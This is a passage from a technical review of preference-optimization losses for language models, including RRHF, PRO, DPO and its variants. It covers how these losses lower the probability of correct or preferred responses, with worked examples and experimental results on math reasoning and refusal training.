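Perplexity doesn't fully explain the difference in accuracy, though. PRO made correct solutions much less likely than RRHF did, yet the model trained with PRO solved more than twice as many problems. Over 100 tokens, the rise in perplexity from 1.60 to 1.80 under RRHF makes a correct solution about 130,000 times less likely, and the rise to 2.34 under PRO makes it about 3 × 10¹⁶ times less likely. So the damage must depend on where the lost probability goes as well as how much is lost. Accuracy may hardly suffer if the probability goes to other sensible wordings, but a model that shifts it to broken text can fail at once. The perplexity of correct solutions can't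 distinguish between these cases.

### Which scores need protection

Wang, Li and colleagues thought it might be enough to protect only the lowest-ranked solutions. The loss pushes every other solution's score above the lowest ones, so keeping the lowest scores from falling might keep the rest from falling too. They tested this by detaching a score only if its solution had the lowest rating.

Counting pairs shows what this changes. If all eight solutions have the same score and different ratings, each of the 28 pairs has a weight of 1/29. The table gives the net push on each solution in multiples of 1/29, and its last column gives the test accuracy of LLaMA-7B.

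| Detached scores | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +7 | +5 | +3 | +1 | −1 | −3 | −5 | −7 | 7.03% |
| Lowest-ranked only | +7 | +5 | +3 | +1 | −1 | −3 | −5 | 0 | 12.57% |
| All dispreferred | +7 | +6 | +5 | +4 | +3 | +2 | +1 | 0 | 25.68% |

With only the last solution protected, the loss still pushed three others down, and accuracy stayed well below SFT's 20.82%. Protecting the lowest score does not create the hoped-for floor, because the other scores can still fall towards it or below it.

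With all dispreferred scores detached, the loss pushes up the scores of seven of the eight solutions, including wrong ones that rank above a worse one. The researchers suspect that this is why the boundary constraint did slightly better, with 26.08% accuracy. The 0.4-point difference is too small to test this explanation, since the boundary version's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 1 point over three runs.

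### Does a weaker push help?

RRHF gives every misordered pair a weight of 1 and sums their gradients, so up to 28 pairs can contribute at once in a list of eight. Before preference training, the model misordered about 31% of pairs of correct and wrong solutions. If the same share applies to the ranked lists, nearly nine of the 28 pairs contribute. The original dialogue experiments used lists of six, with at most 15 pairs.

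Wang, Li and colleagues multiplied RRHF's ranking term by smaller weights to see whether its strength was the problem.

| Weight of the ranking term | 0 (SFT) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 20.82% | 18.75% | 18.01% | 15.05% | 11.79% | 9.83% | 7.51% |

A smaller weight does less harm, but no weight they tried brought accuracy up to SFT's level. They conclude that making the gradient smaller is not enough. That is a fair reading of these runs, although they tried no weight below 0.1, and accuracy must approach SFT's as the weight approaches zero. The weights over all pairs in AFT's own loss always add up to less than 1, yet without a constraint that loss did as badly as RRHF at full strength. The collapse therefore does not require a large total weight.

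The weights are also hard to compare with those in the original RRHF experiments. RRHF's formula sums the SFT loss over tokens, and code that averages it instead makes the ranking term much stronger relative to the SFT term. Such a mismatch could make a harmless weight look destructive.

Yuan and colleagues, who developed RRHF, got poor results with larger ranking weights, and Wang, Li and colleagues cite this in support of their argument. They call the harm significant, although Yuan and colleagues gave no figures. With a weight of 1, the ranking term had helped on dialogue data. The unconstrained loss therefore helped on one task and did harm on another, and Wang, Li and colleagues accept that the best weight probably varies between tasks.

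### PRO with and without its temperature

Without the detached constraint, PRO's dynamic temperature raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy on GSM8K-RANK from 7.18% to 18.73%. With the constraint, it raised accuracy only from 25.43% to 25.84%.

The researchers conclude that the temperature lets PRO lower the scores of dispreferred responses more reasonably, because a larger reward gap brings a larger penalty. But the example with three responses showed that the gradient doesn't always behave this way. The net upward push that the temperature creates in longer lists could explain the result equally well. Under either explanation, the temperature has little left to correct once the constraint has removed the downward push.

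In PRO's dialogue experiments, removing the temperature hardly mattered as long as the loss included SFT. The contrast with GSM8K-RANK may be due to its longer lists, its different task, or the weight of the SFT term. PRO's rule sets that weight at 2.45 for eight responses, so if the GSM8K-RANK runs weighted SFT and the ranking term equally, SFT had less than half its intended weight.

### The comparison with RFT

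The constrained losses beat plain SFT by about five points on LLaMA-7B, but plain SFT used only the reference solutions, while the ranking losses also had eight sampled solutions to each problem. RFT is the fairer comparison because it also learns from the samples.

| Training of LLaMA-7B | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| SFT on the reference solutions | 20.82% |
| RFT | 25.09% |
| RRHF, detached | 25.53% |
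| AFT, detached | 25.68% |
| PRO, detached | 25.82% |
| AFT, boundary constraint | 26.08% |

The accuracies below the first row are all within one percentage point of each other. On a test of 919 problems, an accuracy of 25% has a standard error of about 1.4 points from the choice of problems alone. Part of that error cancels when all the models are tested on the same problems, but the table still isn't enough to rank these methods.

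The boundary version of AFT beat RFT on all four models, by 0.76 to 0.99 points. That consistency suggests a small real advantage, although the researchers also tuned b on a validation set. They ran a larger comparison with only two grades, correct and wrong, on GSM8K, algebra problems (AQUA) and commonsense questions (ECQA). Averaged over the three datasets and four models, SFT reached 49.0%, RFT 51.0%, detached AFT 51.3% and boundary AFT 51.2%. The boundary version did slightly worse than RFT on LLaMA2-7B, as did the detached version on LLaMA-13B.

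It is not surprising that the detached losses performed close to RFT, since both only raise the scores of good samples. RFT weights those samples equally, while a detached loss weights them by ranking. The detached runs show that removing the downward push removed the harm, but they can't show that a model benefits from learning what to avoid when a constraint controls that push. Only the boundary constraint keeps a controlled downward push. It beat the detached version by 0.4 points on GSM8K-RANK and did slightly worse than it in the larger comparison.

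### What the experiment implies for DPO

Wang, Li and colleagues also criticize DPO, based on an analysis of its gradient. They didn't train a model with it because, they say, no official code was available for the ranked version. They correctly find that DPO keeps lowering the scores of dispreferred responses, but their account of β's role doesn't match the DPO paper.

According to the GSM8K-RANK paper, DPO's developers saw models degenerate and avoided the problem by choosing a very small β, such as 0.1, to keep the gradient small. But the developers, Rafailov and colleagues, credit the sigmoid weight with preventing degeneration and use β to set the strength of the KL constraint. In their film-review experiment, they varied β from 0.05 to 5, with larger values keeping the model closer to the reference. They also say they hardly tuned β for summarization, so they don't seem to have been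 searching for a value that prevented degeneration.

The two accounts lead to opposite advice for developers worried about degeneration. If a small β protects the model by weakening the gradient, they should lower β. If β sets how strongly the model is tied to the reference model, they should raise it. An experiment by Hiss and colleagues on long sums provides a test. The model judged its own correct solutions, and DPO trained on the best and worst of them.

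| β | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 5.1% | 6.5% | 8.8% | 12.8% | 13.6% |

The model got 10.6% right before training. DPO with β = 0.1 halved that accuracy, and only the two largest values of β improved it. Even the best setting remained below SFT, at 14.6%. Hiss and colleagues attribute the need for a large β to noisy preferences, since the model judged its own solutions poorly. Their result still contradicts the idea that a small β is the safe choice.

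Wang, Li and colleagues also write DPO with scores averaged over tokens, while DPO itself uses sums. Suppose the scores of two 100-token responses have moved apart by 0.5 per token relative to the reference model. With sums, the margin is 50, and at β = 0.1 the gradient weight has fallen from 0.05 to 0.0007. With averages, the margin is 0.5 and the weight is still 0.049. The sigmoid that Rafailov and colleagues rely on would therefore barely reduce the weight in the averaged version. The GSM8K-RANK results suggest that DPO may have the same fault, but they don't show how much harm it would have done.

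### Later evidence on reasoning tasks

No direct replication of GSM8K-RANK seems to exist, but later work on reasoning gives the argument partial support. *Olapa-MCoT* (2023), which aims to improve mathematical reasoning in Chinese, also reports problems that a model could solve before RRHF training but not afterwards. It explains this differently, arguing that RRHF works on the probabilities of individual tokens and ignores whether the whole argument is sound. To address this, it adds a loss that rewards similarity in meaning to the target solution.

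Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test of DPO in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*. They collected about 220,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Eurus, on these pairs together with 340,000 general preference pairs. Its average over twelve benchmarks fell from 46.5 after SFT to 44.5 after DPO. Accuracy on LeetCode programming problems dropped from 20.0% to 8.3%, and on competition mathematics from 32.6% to 28.3%. The model did improve on tasks where it could revise its work over several turns. Training on the same data with two other preference losses, KTO and NCA, improved performance.

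The Eurus result agrees with the warning about unconstrained losses on reasoning data, but Yuan, Cui and colleagues locate the problem in the score of the preferred response. They found that models reasoned better when the implicit reward of correct solutions ended up higher. For their separate reward model, trained on the same data, they added a term that raises the rewards of correct solutions and further lowers those of incorrect ones.

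The experiments on long sums show that pushing down the scores of incorrect solutions doesn't always hurt reasoning. Hiss and colleagues trained on problems that the model usually got wrong and compared three methods, none with a detached or boundary constraint. SFT on all correct samples, which is essentially RFT, raised accuracy from 10.6% to 30.2%. DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions reached 34.9%, and the RRHF variant with a ranking weight of 0.1 reached 39.8%. However, after DPO the model solved only 62% of problems at least once in eight attempts, compared with 73% after SFT. The RRHF variant raised this share to 77.5%, though most of its success came from its SFT term.

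Three choices may have protected these models. The researchers tuned β and the ranking weight, used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, and kept the RRHF hinge.

Their GSM8K runs come closer to testing the mechanism that Wang, Li and colleagues proposed. All the training solutions were correct, so any solution that a ranking loss pushed down was a good one. When Hiss and colleagues ranked the solutions at random, the RRHF variant lowered accuracy from 67.8% to 64.6%, even with a ranking weight of only 0.1, while DPO left it at 67.7%. SFT, which doesn't push any solutions down, reached 68.1%.

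## Why DPO can make preferred responses less likely

Minimizing the DPO loss often lowers the probability of the preferred responses, just as the unconstrained ranking losses lowered the probability of correct solutions on GSM8K-RANK. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

When preferred responses lose probability, other responses must gain it. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, such as paraphrases of it, and catastrophic if they are much worse, such as ones that mean the opposite. They expect almost any displacement to do harm in mathematics, where only a few responses to a problem are correct.

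### Preferring "No" to "Never"

Earlier explanations attributed displacement to long responses, large datasets or the SFT stage before DPO. Razin and colleagues showed that displacement can occur with one prompt and single-token answers. They used statements from the Persona dataset, to which a model replies with a word such as "Yes" or "No". They fine-tuned each model on the preferred word, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

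| Model | Preferred | Dispreferred | Probability of the preferred word | Gaining words with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | None listed |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | None listed |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | None listed |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

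The largest fall in a preferred response's probability, from 0.99 to 0.03, was harmless because the probability went to other spellings of the same answer, such as "yes" in lower case. The harmful falls occurred when the two responses in a pair had similar meanings. Razin and colleagues got similar results with IPO's squared loss and with models that had skipped the SFT stage.

Training a model to prefer "No" can make "Yes" more likely because of how the model computes probabilities. The network turns the prompt into a vector called the hidden embedding, and each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, called its unembedding. The inner product of the two is the token's logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. A DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the dispreferred token's.

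Suppose one coordinate of these vectors measures agreement, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −1.5. "No" minus "Never" is then +0.5, which points towards agreement. Moving the hidden embedding by that amount changes the logits by +0.5 for "Yes", −0.5 for "No" and −0.75 for "Never". The margin of "No" over "Never" grows by 0.25, which lowers the loss, but "Yes" gains the most. Training also adjusts the unembeddings, which directly raises the logit of "No", so displacement occurs only if the effect of moving the hidden embedding is larger.

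### Safety training that reduced refusals

The same thing happened when Razin and colleagues used DPO to train models to refuse unsafe requests. They started from Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most of the prompts in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt. A judge model labeled each response as refusing or complying, and refusals ranked higher. If both responses refused or both complied, a reward model chose between them.

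After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. This training was meant only to increase refusals, whereas safety training often trades refusals against helpfulness.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, much like a pair of "No" and "Never". Training only on these pairs lowered the refusal rate as much as training on the full dataset, and so did training only on pairs in which both responses complied.

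### Gradient entanglement

For longer responses, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, who had plotted both log-probabilities during summarization training, traced displacement to what they call gradient entanglement. A DPO step moves the parameters along ∇s⁺ and against ∇s⁻, with equal weights. To a first approximation, it changes the two log-probabilities by

preferred: C (‖∇s⁺‖² − ∇s⁺ · ∇s⁻)

dispreferred: C (∇s⁺ · ∇s⁻ − ‖∇s⁻‖²)

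where C is the learning rate times the gradient weight. Each response's change depends on the other's gradient through the inner product ∇s⁺ · ∇s⁻, which is large when the same parameter change would raise both responses. The preferred response becomes less likely when the inner product exceeds ‖∇s⁺‖². With C = 1, the possible outcomes look like this:

| ‖∇s⁺‖² | ‖∇s⁻‖² | Inner product | Preferred | Dispreferred | Margin |
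|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 2 | +2 | −7 | +9 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

The margin never shrinks, because it changes by C‖∇s⁺ − ∇s⁻‖². Yuan, Zeng and colleagues often found that the dispreferred response had the larger gradient, as in the second row, where both responses become less likely.

Shared wording can make the inner product large. Suppose labelers prefer the response "Positive sentiment" to "Negative sentiment". DPO raises the probability of "sentiment" after "Positive" and lowers it after "Negative". The two contexts are so similar that each push largely carries over to the other. Suppose "sentiment" has a probability of 0.9 after "Positive" and 0.8 after "Negative". The push on a token's logit is proportional to 1 minus the token's probability, so the downward push is twice as large as the upward one (0.2 versus 0.1). If both carry over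 fully, "sentiment" becomes less likely in both contexts.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues prove a version of this for responses that differ in one token. The probabilities of tokens before the difference don't change, because the gradients from the two responses cancel. In the preferred response, the differing token becomes more likely and every shared token after it becomes less likely. If the shared ending is long enough, the whole preferred response becomes less likely. The proof assumes, as in the example, that the model gives the shared ending a higher probability after the preferred token than after the rejected one.

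An experiment tested the prediction by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. With one-word answers, the preferred response became more likely. When "sentiment" was added to both answers, the preferred response became less likely, and with "sentiment based on my judgement" its probability fell further. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for some of the shared words were almost parallel.

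Entanglement affects any loss that pushes the dispreferred response down, but its effect depends on the downward weight w⁻ relative to the upward weight w⁺. In general, the preferred response becomes more likely as long as the inner product of the two responses' score gradients is below (w⁺/w⁻)‖∇s⁺‖². RRHF's SFT term increases w⁺. In summarization runs with Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B, RRHF consistently raised the preferred response's log-probability, while DPO lowered the log-probabilities of both responses. A detached constraint sets w⁻ to zero, so a pair can no longer make its own preferred response less likely in this way.

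### Measuring similarity inside the model

Shared words are only a rough guide to whether a model processes two responses similarly. Razin and colleagues therefore proposed the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, which compares hidden embeddings. Let H⁺ be the sum of the model's hidden embeddings over all token positions in the preferred response, and H⁻ the same sum for the dispreferred one. Then

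CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

The score has the same form as the condition for gradient entanglement, with summed embeddings in place of gradients. A higher score predicts more displacement. If H⁺ is (3, 1) and H⁻ is (4, 2), the score is 14 − 10 = 4. If H⁻ is (−1, 3) instead, the score is 0 − 10 = −10. The formula comes from an analysis that treats hidden embeddings as free parameters, and it replaces a set of coefficients, which are mostly positive in practice, with 1. Computing the score takes one pass through the data and no training.

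To test the score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and took five subsets of 512 pairs, from the lowest scores to the highest. They trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on each subset. For all three models, the log-probability of preferred responses rose on the lowest-scoring subset and fell more sharply on subsets with higher scores. Tests on AlpacaFarm, another preference dataset, gave similar results.

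Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement. Almost all subsets chosen by edit distance raised the preferred log-probability, whether the responses were close in wording or far apart. Near-identical wording can cause displacement in a controlled test, as in the GPT-2 experiment, but it is a poor way to find the pairs responsible in ordinary preference data.

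CHES is also sensitive to length. More than 99% of the inner products between Llama-3-8B's embeddings for two responses are positive, so a long dispreferred response adds many positive terms and tends to raise the score. Razin and colleagues use a length-corrected version for filtering.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, studied where probability goes when a loss makes a response less likely. When training lowers one token's probability in a softmax, it raises each other token's logit in proportion to that other token's current probability, so the most likely of them gains most. If the lowered token was already unlikely, it had little probability to lose, and most of the top token's gain comes from the remaining tokens. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

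In this example, the vocabulary has four tokens. The dispreferred token has a probability of 0.01, and the preferred token is not the most likely one. The table shows the effect of one step of size 1.

| | Favorite | Preferred | Other | Dispreferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Change in logit, downward push only | +0.70 | +0.20 | +0.09 | −0.99 |
| Probability after downward push only | 0.803 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.002 |
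| Probability after both DPO pushes | 0.523 | 0.407 | 0.067 | 0.003 |

In the third row, the favorite gains 0.103 in probability, of which only 0.008 comes from the dispreferred token. The preferred token loses 0.061 even though its logit rose, because the favorite's logit rose more.

If the dispreferred token is instead the favorite itself, the same downward push lowers it from 0.70 to 0.60 and raises the other three tokens, with the preferred one going from 0.20 to 0.28. Ren and Sutherland use this to explain why DPO tends to work better on responses the model has just written, which have high probability under the model, than on responses from elsewhere. DPO doesn't correct for this difference at the start of training, when every pair gets the same gradient weight.

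Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained the models on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the log-probabilities of many kinds of response. During DPO, both responses in the pair became less likely, and so did ChatGPT's paraphrases of them. The displacement was therefore not benign, at least for the paraphrases they tracked.

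To find which tokens had gained probability, Ren and Sutherland took the model's most likely next token at each position of the preferred response and added up the log-probabilities. Over eight epochs (passes through the data) of DPO, this sum rose from −113 to −63. SFT had raised the log-probability of the preferred response itself only from −130 to −90. The tokens in the sum don't form a text that the model would write, because each was predicted from the preferred response's preceding words and not from the other tokens in the sum. But the rise shows that the model became much more certain of its top predictions. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

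The last row of the four-token table points to a gap in this explanation. When both DPO pushes apply, the preferred token's probability doubles. The upward push exactly cancels the squeeze, so the logits change by +1 for the preferred token, −1 for the dispreferred one and zero for the others. Razin and colleagues prove that DPO never makes the preferred response less likely when responses are one token long and the hidden embedding is fixed, which is the setting in which Ren and Sutherland derived the effect. The displacement in Razin and colleagues' single-token tests must therefore involve changes in the hidden embedding. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect is more complicated in real models, where the two pushes act on different sequences and need not cancel.

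Squeezing is therefore only one possible contributor to displacement, although some later papers use the two terms interchangeably. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, cites squeezing as a reason to control the downward push on dispreferred responses. It attributes the problem to dispreferred responses that are already easy to reject, because DPO's sigmoid weight often doesn't shrink their gradients enough.

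### When a decline is correct

Some preferred responses ought to become less likely. A response can win one comparison and lose most others, and a good ranking would then place it low. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, derive a condition for when a DPO step raises a response. It compares two win rates:

true win rate = average chance that labelers prefer y to its opponents

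implied win rate = average of σ(β(s_y − s_opponent))

Both averages are over the responses compared with y in the preference data. The step raises y if its true win rate is above the implied rate and lowers y if it is below. The change grows with the gap between the two rates and with how often y appears in the data.

At the start of training, all scores are zero, so every implied win rate is 50%. If a response wins 40% of its comparisons, its score will fall, even though it is preferred in some pairs. If it wins 60%, its score will rise at first. But if its βs then exceeds its opponents' by 1, its implied win rate is 73%, and the next step lowers its score. A preferred response's score can therefore drop because its implied win rate was higher than its actual one.

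This condition can't explain most displacement in practice. A preferred response that appears in only one pair has a recorded win rate of 100%, which the implied rate can never reach, so its probability should always rise. The condition leaves out how training on one response affects others. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, one DPO step on a single pair made the preferred response more likely and the dispreferred one less likely, as predicted, but it also made a response similar in meaning to the preferred one more likely. After one step on a whole dataset, many preferred responses became less likely, which they attribute partly to correlations in meaning between responses. Razin and colleagues also found displacement with a single prompt, but over a longer training run.

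The condition implies that good responses should appear often in the training data, because they then receive larger updates. A good response that never appears gets no direct signal. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend adding high-quality responses and repeating DPO in rounds, with new responses and an updated reference model each time. New responses also reduce squeezing, since the model assigns them high probability. But the refusal experiment used the models' own responses and still failed, because most pairs compared two responses of the same kind. New responses therefore help only if the two in each pair also differ enough.

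### Reducing displacement without changing the loss

These findings weaken the case for a bound on scores. If a decline is correct or benign, a bound may prevent a useful change. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has made many models better at following instructions, which suggests that displacement is often benign for that task. When displacement is harmful, developers can change the data or the optimizer and keep the DPO loss.

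Filtering removes the pairs that cause the most displacement. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores. Training on these pairs raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding an SFT term to the loss on the full dataset also prevented the drop, but filtering gave higher refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates dropped again when more were kept. DPO also worked without filtering on a separate set of human-labeled SORRY-Bench responses from many models.

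Discarding at least 85% of the data is a major drawback. It also means much less training, which could by itself limit the damage. Less training is unlikely to explain the whole effect, though, because subsets of equal size caused very different amounts of displacement in the UltraFeedback tests.

Ren and Sutherland use the SFT stage to fine-tune the model on both responses in each pair before running ordinary DPO, so that the dispreferred response is no longer unlikely when DPO starts pushing it down. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than one fine-tuned only on preferred responses. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude 3. After six epochs, it won 67% and 54%. The other responses they tracked also lost probability more slowly than with the usual SFT stage.

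*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) changes only the optimizer. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) first takes a small trial step that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and then uses that gradient to update the original parameters. The paper's version, logits-SAM, takes the trial step only in the output layer. This adds 2–3% to training time, whereas full SAM nearly doubles it.

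When the loss pushes the dispreferred token down, SAM's trial step first makes that token slightly more likely, and the squeezing effect is weaker at that point. In the four-token example, a deliberately large SAM correction leaves the most likely token at 0.773 instead of 0.803 and the preferred token at 0.161 instead of 0.139, so the squeeze is smaller but still present. In training runs with GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, SAM raised the log-probability of the preferred response and stopped the model's most confident response from becoming more likely.

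Logits-SAM improved quality modestly. On Pythia-2.8B, it raised DPO's win rate against the preferred responses in the dataset from 56.4% to 60.5% for Anthropic dialogue and from 34.8% to 36.6% for Reddit summaries. On Mistral-7B, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 13.1% to 13.9%, and the win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 19.0% to 23.1%.

These gains depend on ρ, the size of the trial step. Luo and colleagues tested four values on summaries, and only ρ = 0.0001 improved the win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries. The other three lowered it, two of them to below 30%. These results don't fully support their description of logits-SAM as robust to the choice of ρ.

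Luo and colleagues also repeated the refusal experiment with Gemma-2B-IT. Here the CHES filter removed half of the pairs.

| Training | Refusals, training prompts | Refusals, test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 72.3% |
| DPO | 77.0% | 70.8% |
| DPO with logits-SAM | 81.4% | 75.4% |
| DPO on filtered data | 84.6% | 78.5% |
| DPO on filtered data with logits-SAM | 93.2% | 87.7% |

Combining the two remedies worked much better than using either alone. But DPO lowered refusals on the training prompts by only 3.5 points, compared with 25.7 points in the original experiment on the same model. Luo and colleagues trained for one epoch with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and such settings may matter as much as the remedies. Keeping half the data after filtering also worked for them, although Razin and colleagues had found that keeping more than 15% failed. The test rates are all consistent with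 a set of 65 prompts. If that was the size, DPO lost only one refusal on the test set and logits-SAM alone gained two. The table is therefore good evidence for the combination but weak evidence that logits-SAM alone repairs severe displacement.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* that filtering out pairs with a small difference in likelihood may discard useful information. Their method, ComPO, trains on clear pairs in the usual way. For the others, it makes small random changes to the model's output layer, checks whether each change makes the preferred response more likely and the dispreferred one less likely, and combines these yes-or-no results into an update. Chen and colleagues report higher length-corrected win rates than existing methods, and changes in likelihood that are consistent with less displacement.

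*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) also argues for keeping the difficult pairs. Its method, MixDPO, uses a curriculum to order the training examples. On UltraFeedback with Llama-3-8B, MixDPO outperformed DPO-Positive and DPO with an added likelihood term, both of which alter the loss to prevent displacement.

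## Keeping the preferred response likely: DPO-Positive and an added likelihood term

Two methods from early 2024 change the DPO loss itself, rather than the data or the optimizer, to push the preferred response's probability up more strongly. DPO-Positive adds a penalty when the preferred response becomes less likely than under the reference model. DPO+NLL adds an SFT loss on the preferred response, as RRHF and PRO already did. DPO-Positive and DPO+NLL usually stop the preferred response from losing probability, but neither removes DPO's push to lower the probability of the dispreferred response.

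### The DPO-Positive penalty

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues introduced DPO-Positive in *Smaug* (2024). With s and m for DPO's score and margin, the loss for a pair is

L = −log σ(β(m − λ max(0, −s⁺)))

While the preferred response is at least as likely under the policy as under the reference model, the penalty is zero and the loss is the same as DPO's. Once s⁺ is negative, each further unit decrease in s⁺ reduces the margin by 1 + λ, compared with 1 under DPO.

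In the running example, the preferred response has fallen from 0.4 to 0.2 and the dispreferred one from 0.1 to 0.01. The preferred score is −0.69 and the margin is 1.61. With λ = 5, the value that Cho and colleagues take from the original work, the penalty is 3.47, which reduces the margin to −1.86. The loss was 0.69 before training. With β = 0.1, it rises to 0.79 under DPO-Positive but falls to 0.62 under DPO. The model that raised the preferred response to 0.8 has no penalty, so its loss is 0.62 under both methods.

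When s⁺ is negative, the gradient weights are

w⁺ = (1 + λ) β σ(−βu)

w⁻ = β σ(−βu)

where u is the margin after the penalty. In the example, the upward weight is 0.33 and the downward weight 0.055, whereas DPO gives both responses 0.046. The downward push has grown slightly too, because the penalty makes the margin look smaller and the sigmoid fades later.

The ratio of the weights matters because of gradient entanglement. In the earlier example, with squared gradient lengths of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, a DPO step made both responses less likely. Any ratio above 1.25 makes the preferred response more likely. With λ = 5 the ratio is 6, and the same step raises the preferred log-probability by 19 and the dispreferred one by 21, so the margin shrinks by 2.

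This strong push ends once the preferred response regains its reference probability. DPO-Positive therefore puts a soft floor under that probability and is ordinary DPO above it.

DPO-Positive targets pairs that differ in only a few tokens, such as two solutions identical except for one wrong number. In these pairs, gradient entanglement can lower the probability of the shared text that follows the difference. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish language model, refers to studies in which DPO-Positive outperformed DPO, particularly on such pairs. But Razin and colleagues found that edit distance did not predict displacement in ordinary preference data, so an advantage on near-identical pairs may not carry over to other datasets.

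DPOP is an abbreviation for DPO-Positive, but *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses it for a different method, which penalizes the response that the reference model produces by choosing its most likely token at each step.

### Adding SFT on the preferred response

DPO+NLL adds the negative log-likelihood of the preferred response to the DPO loss, with a weight α:

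L = −log σ(βm) − α log P(y⁺ | x)

w⁺ = β σ(−βm) + α

w⁻ = β σ(−βm)

The sigmoid is always below 1, so the DPO part of the upward push is below β. Cho and colleagues point out that with β = 0.1 and α = 1, the SFT part is at least ten times as large. At the start of training it is 20 times as large. Its share grows as the margin widens, because α stays constant while the sigmoid shrinks.

This calculation sums the SFT loss over tokens. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used the same β and α in its main experiment but divided the SFT loss by the response's length. For a 100-token response, that reduces the SFT part from 1 to 0.01.

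| Margin | DPO part of the upward push | SFT share, summed over tokens | SFT share, averaged over 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 95% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.027 | 97% | 27% |
| 30 | 0.005 | 99.5% | 68% |
| 50 | 0.0007 | 99.9% | 94% |

With averaging, DPO supplies most of the gradient at first and SFT supplies most of it later. The ratio of upward to downward weight starts at only 1.2, just below the 1.25 needed in the entanglement example, so the preferred response there would lose a little probability before the SFT term raised it again. With summing, the ratio starts at 21.

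Unlike the DPO-Positive penalty, the SFT term keeps raising the preferred response's probability until it reaches 1, whatever probability the reference model gave it. The quality of the preferred responses therefore matters more. If they are worse than what the model already writes, as with Alpaca and the Anthropic dialogue data, an SFT term trains the model to imitate them, while DPO-Positive only keeps them from becoming less likely.

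### The iterative reasoning experiment

Pang and colleagues tested the SFT term on Meta's Llama-2-70B-Chat. For each of about 7,500 GSM8K training problems, the model wrote 30 solutions. The researchers paired solutions that had the right final answer with solutions that had a wrong one, making up to ten pairs per problem and 55,000 to 60,000 in total. They trained the model on these pairs, then repeated the procedure using the newly trained model both to write the solutions and as the reference model. They ran similar experiments on ARC-Challenge, which has multiple-choice science questions, and on MATH, which has competition problems.

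The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly. All rows except the first and last use pairs or preferred solutions from the first round.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on the preferred solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| The same SFT, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO+NLL | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
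| DPO+NLL, final round | 81.6 | 86.7 | 20.8 |

On the same pairs, adding the SFT term to DPO raised scores by 11.3 points on GSM8K, 5.3 on MATH and 2.0 on ARC-Challenge. Doing SFT first and DPO afterwards did not produce these gains, and on GSM8K and MATH it was worse than DPO alone.

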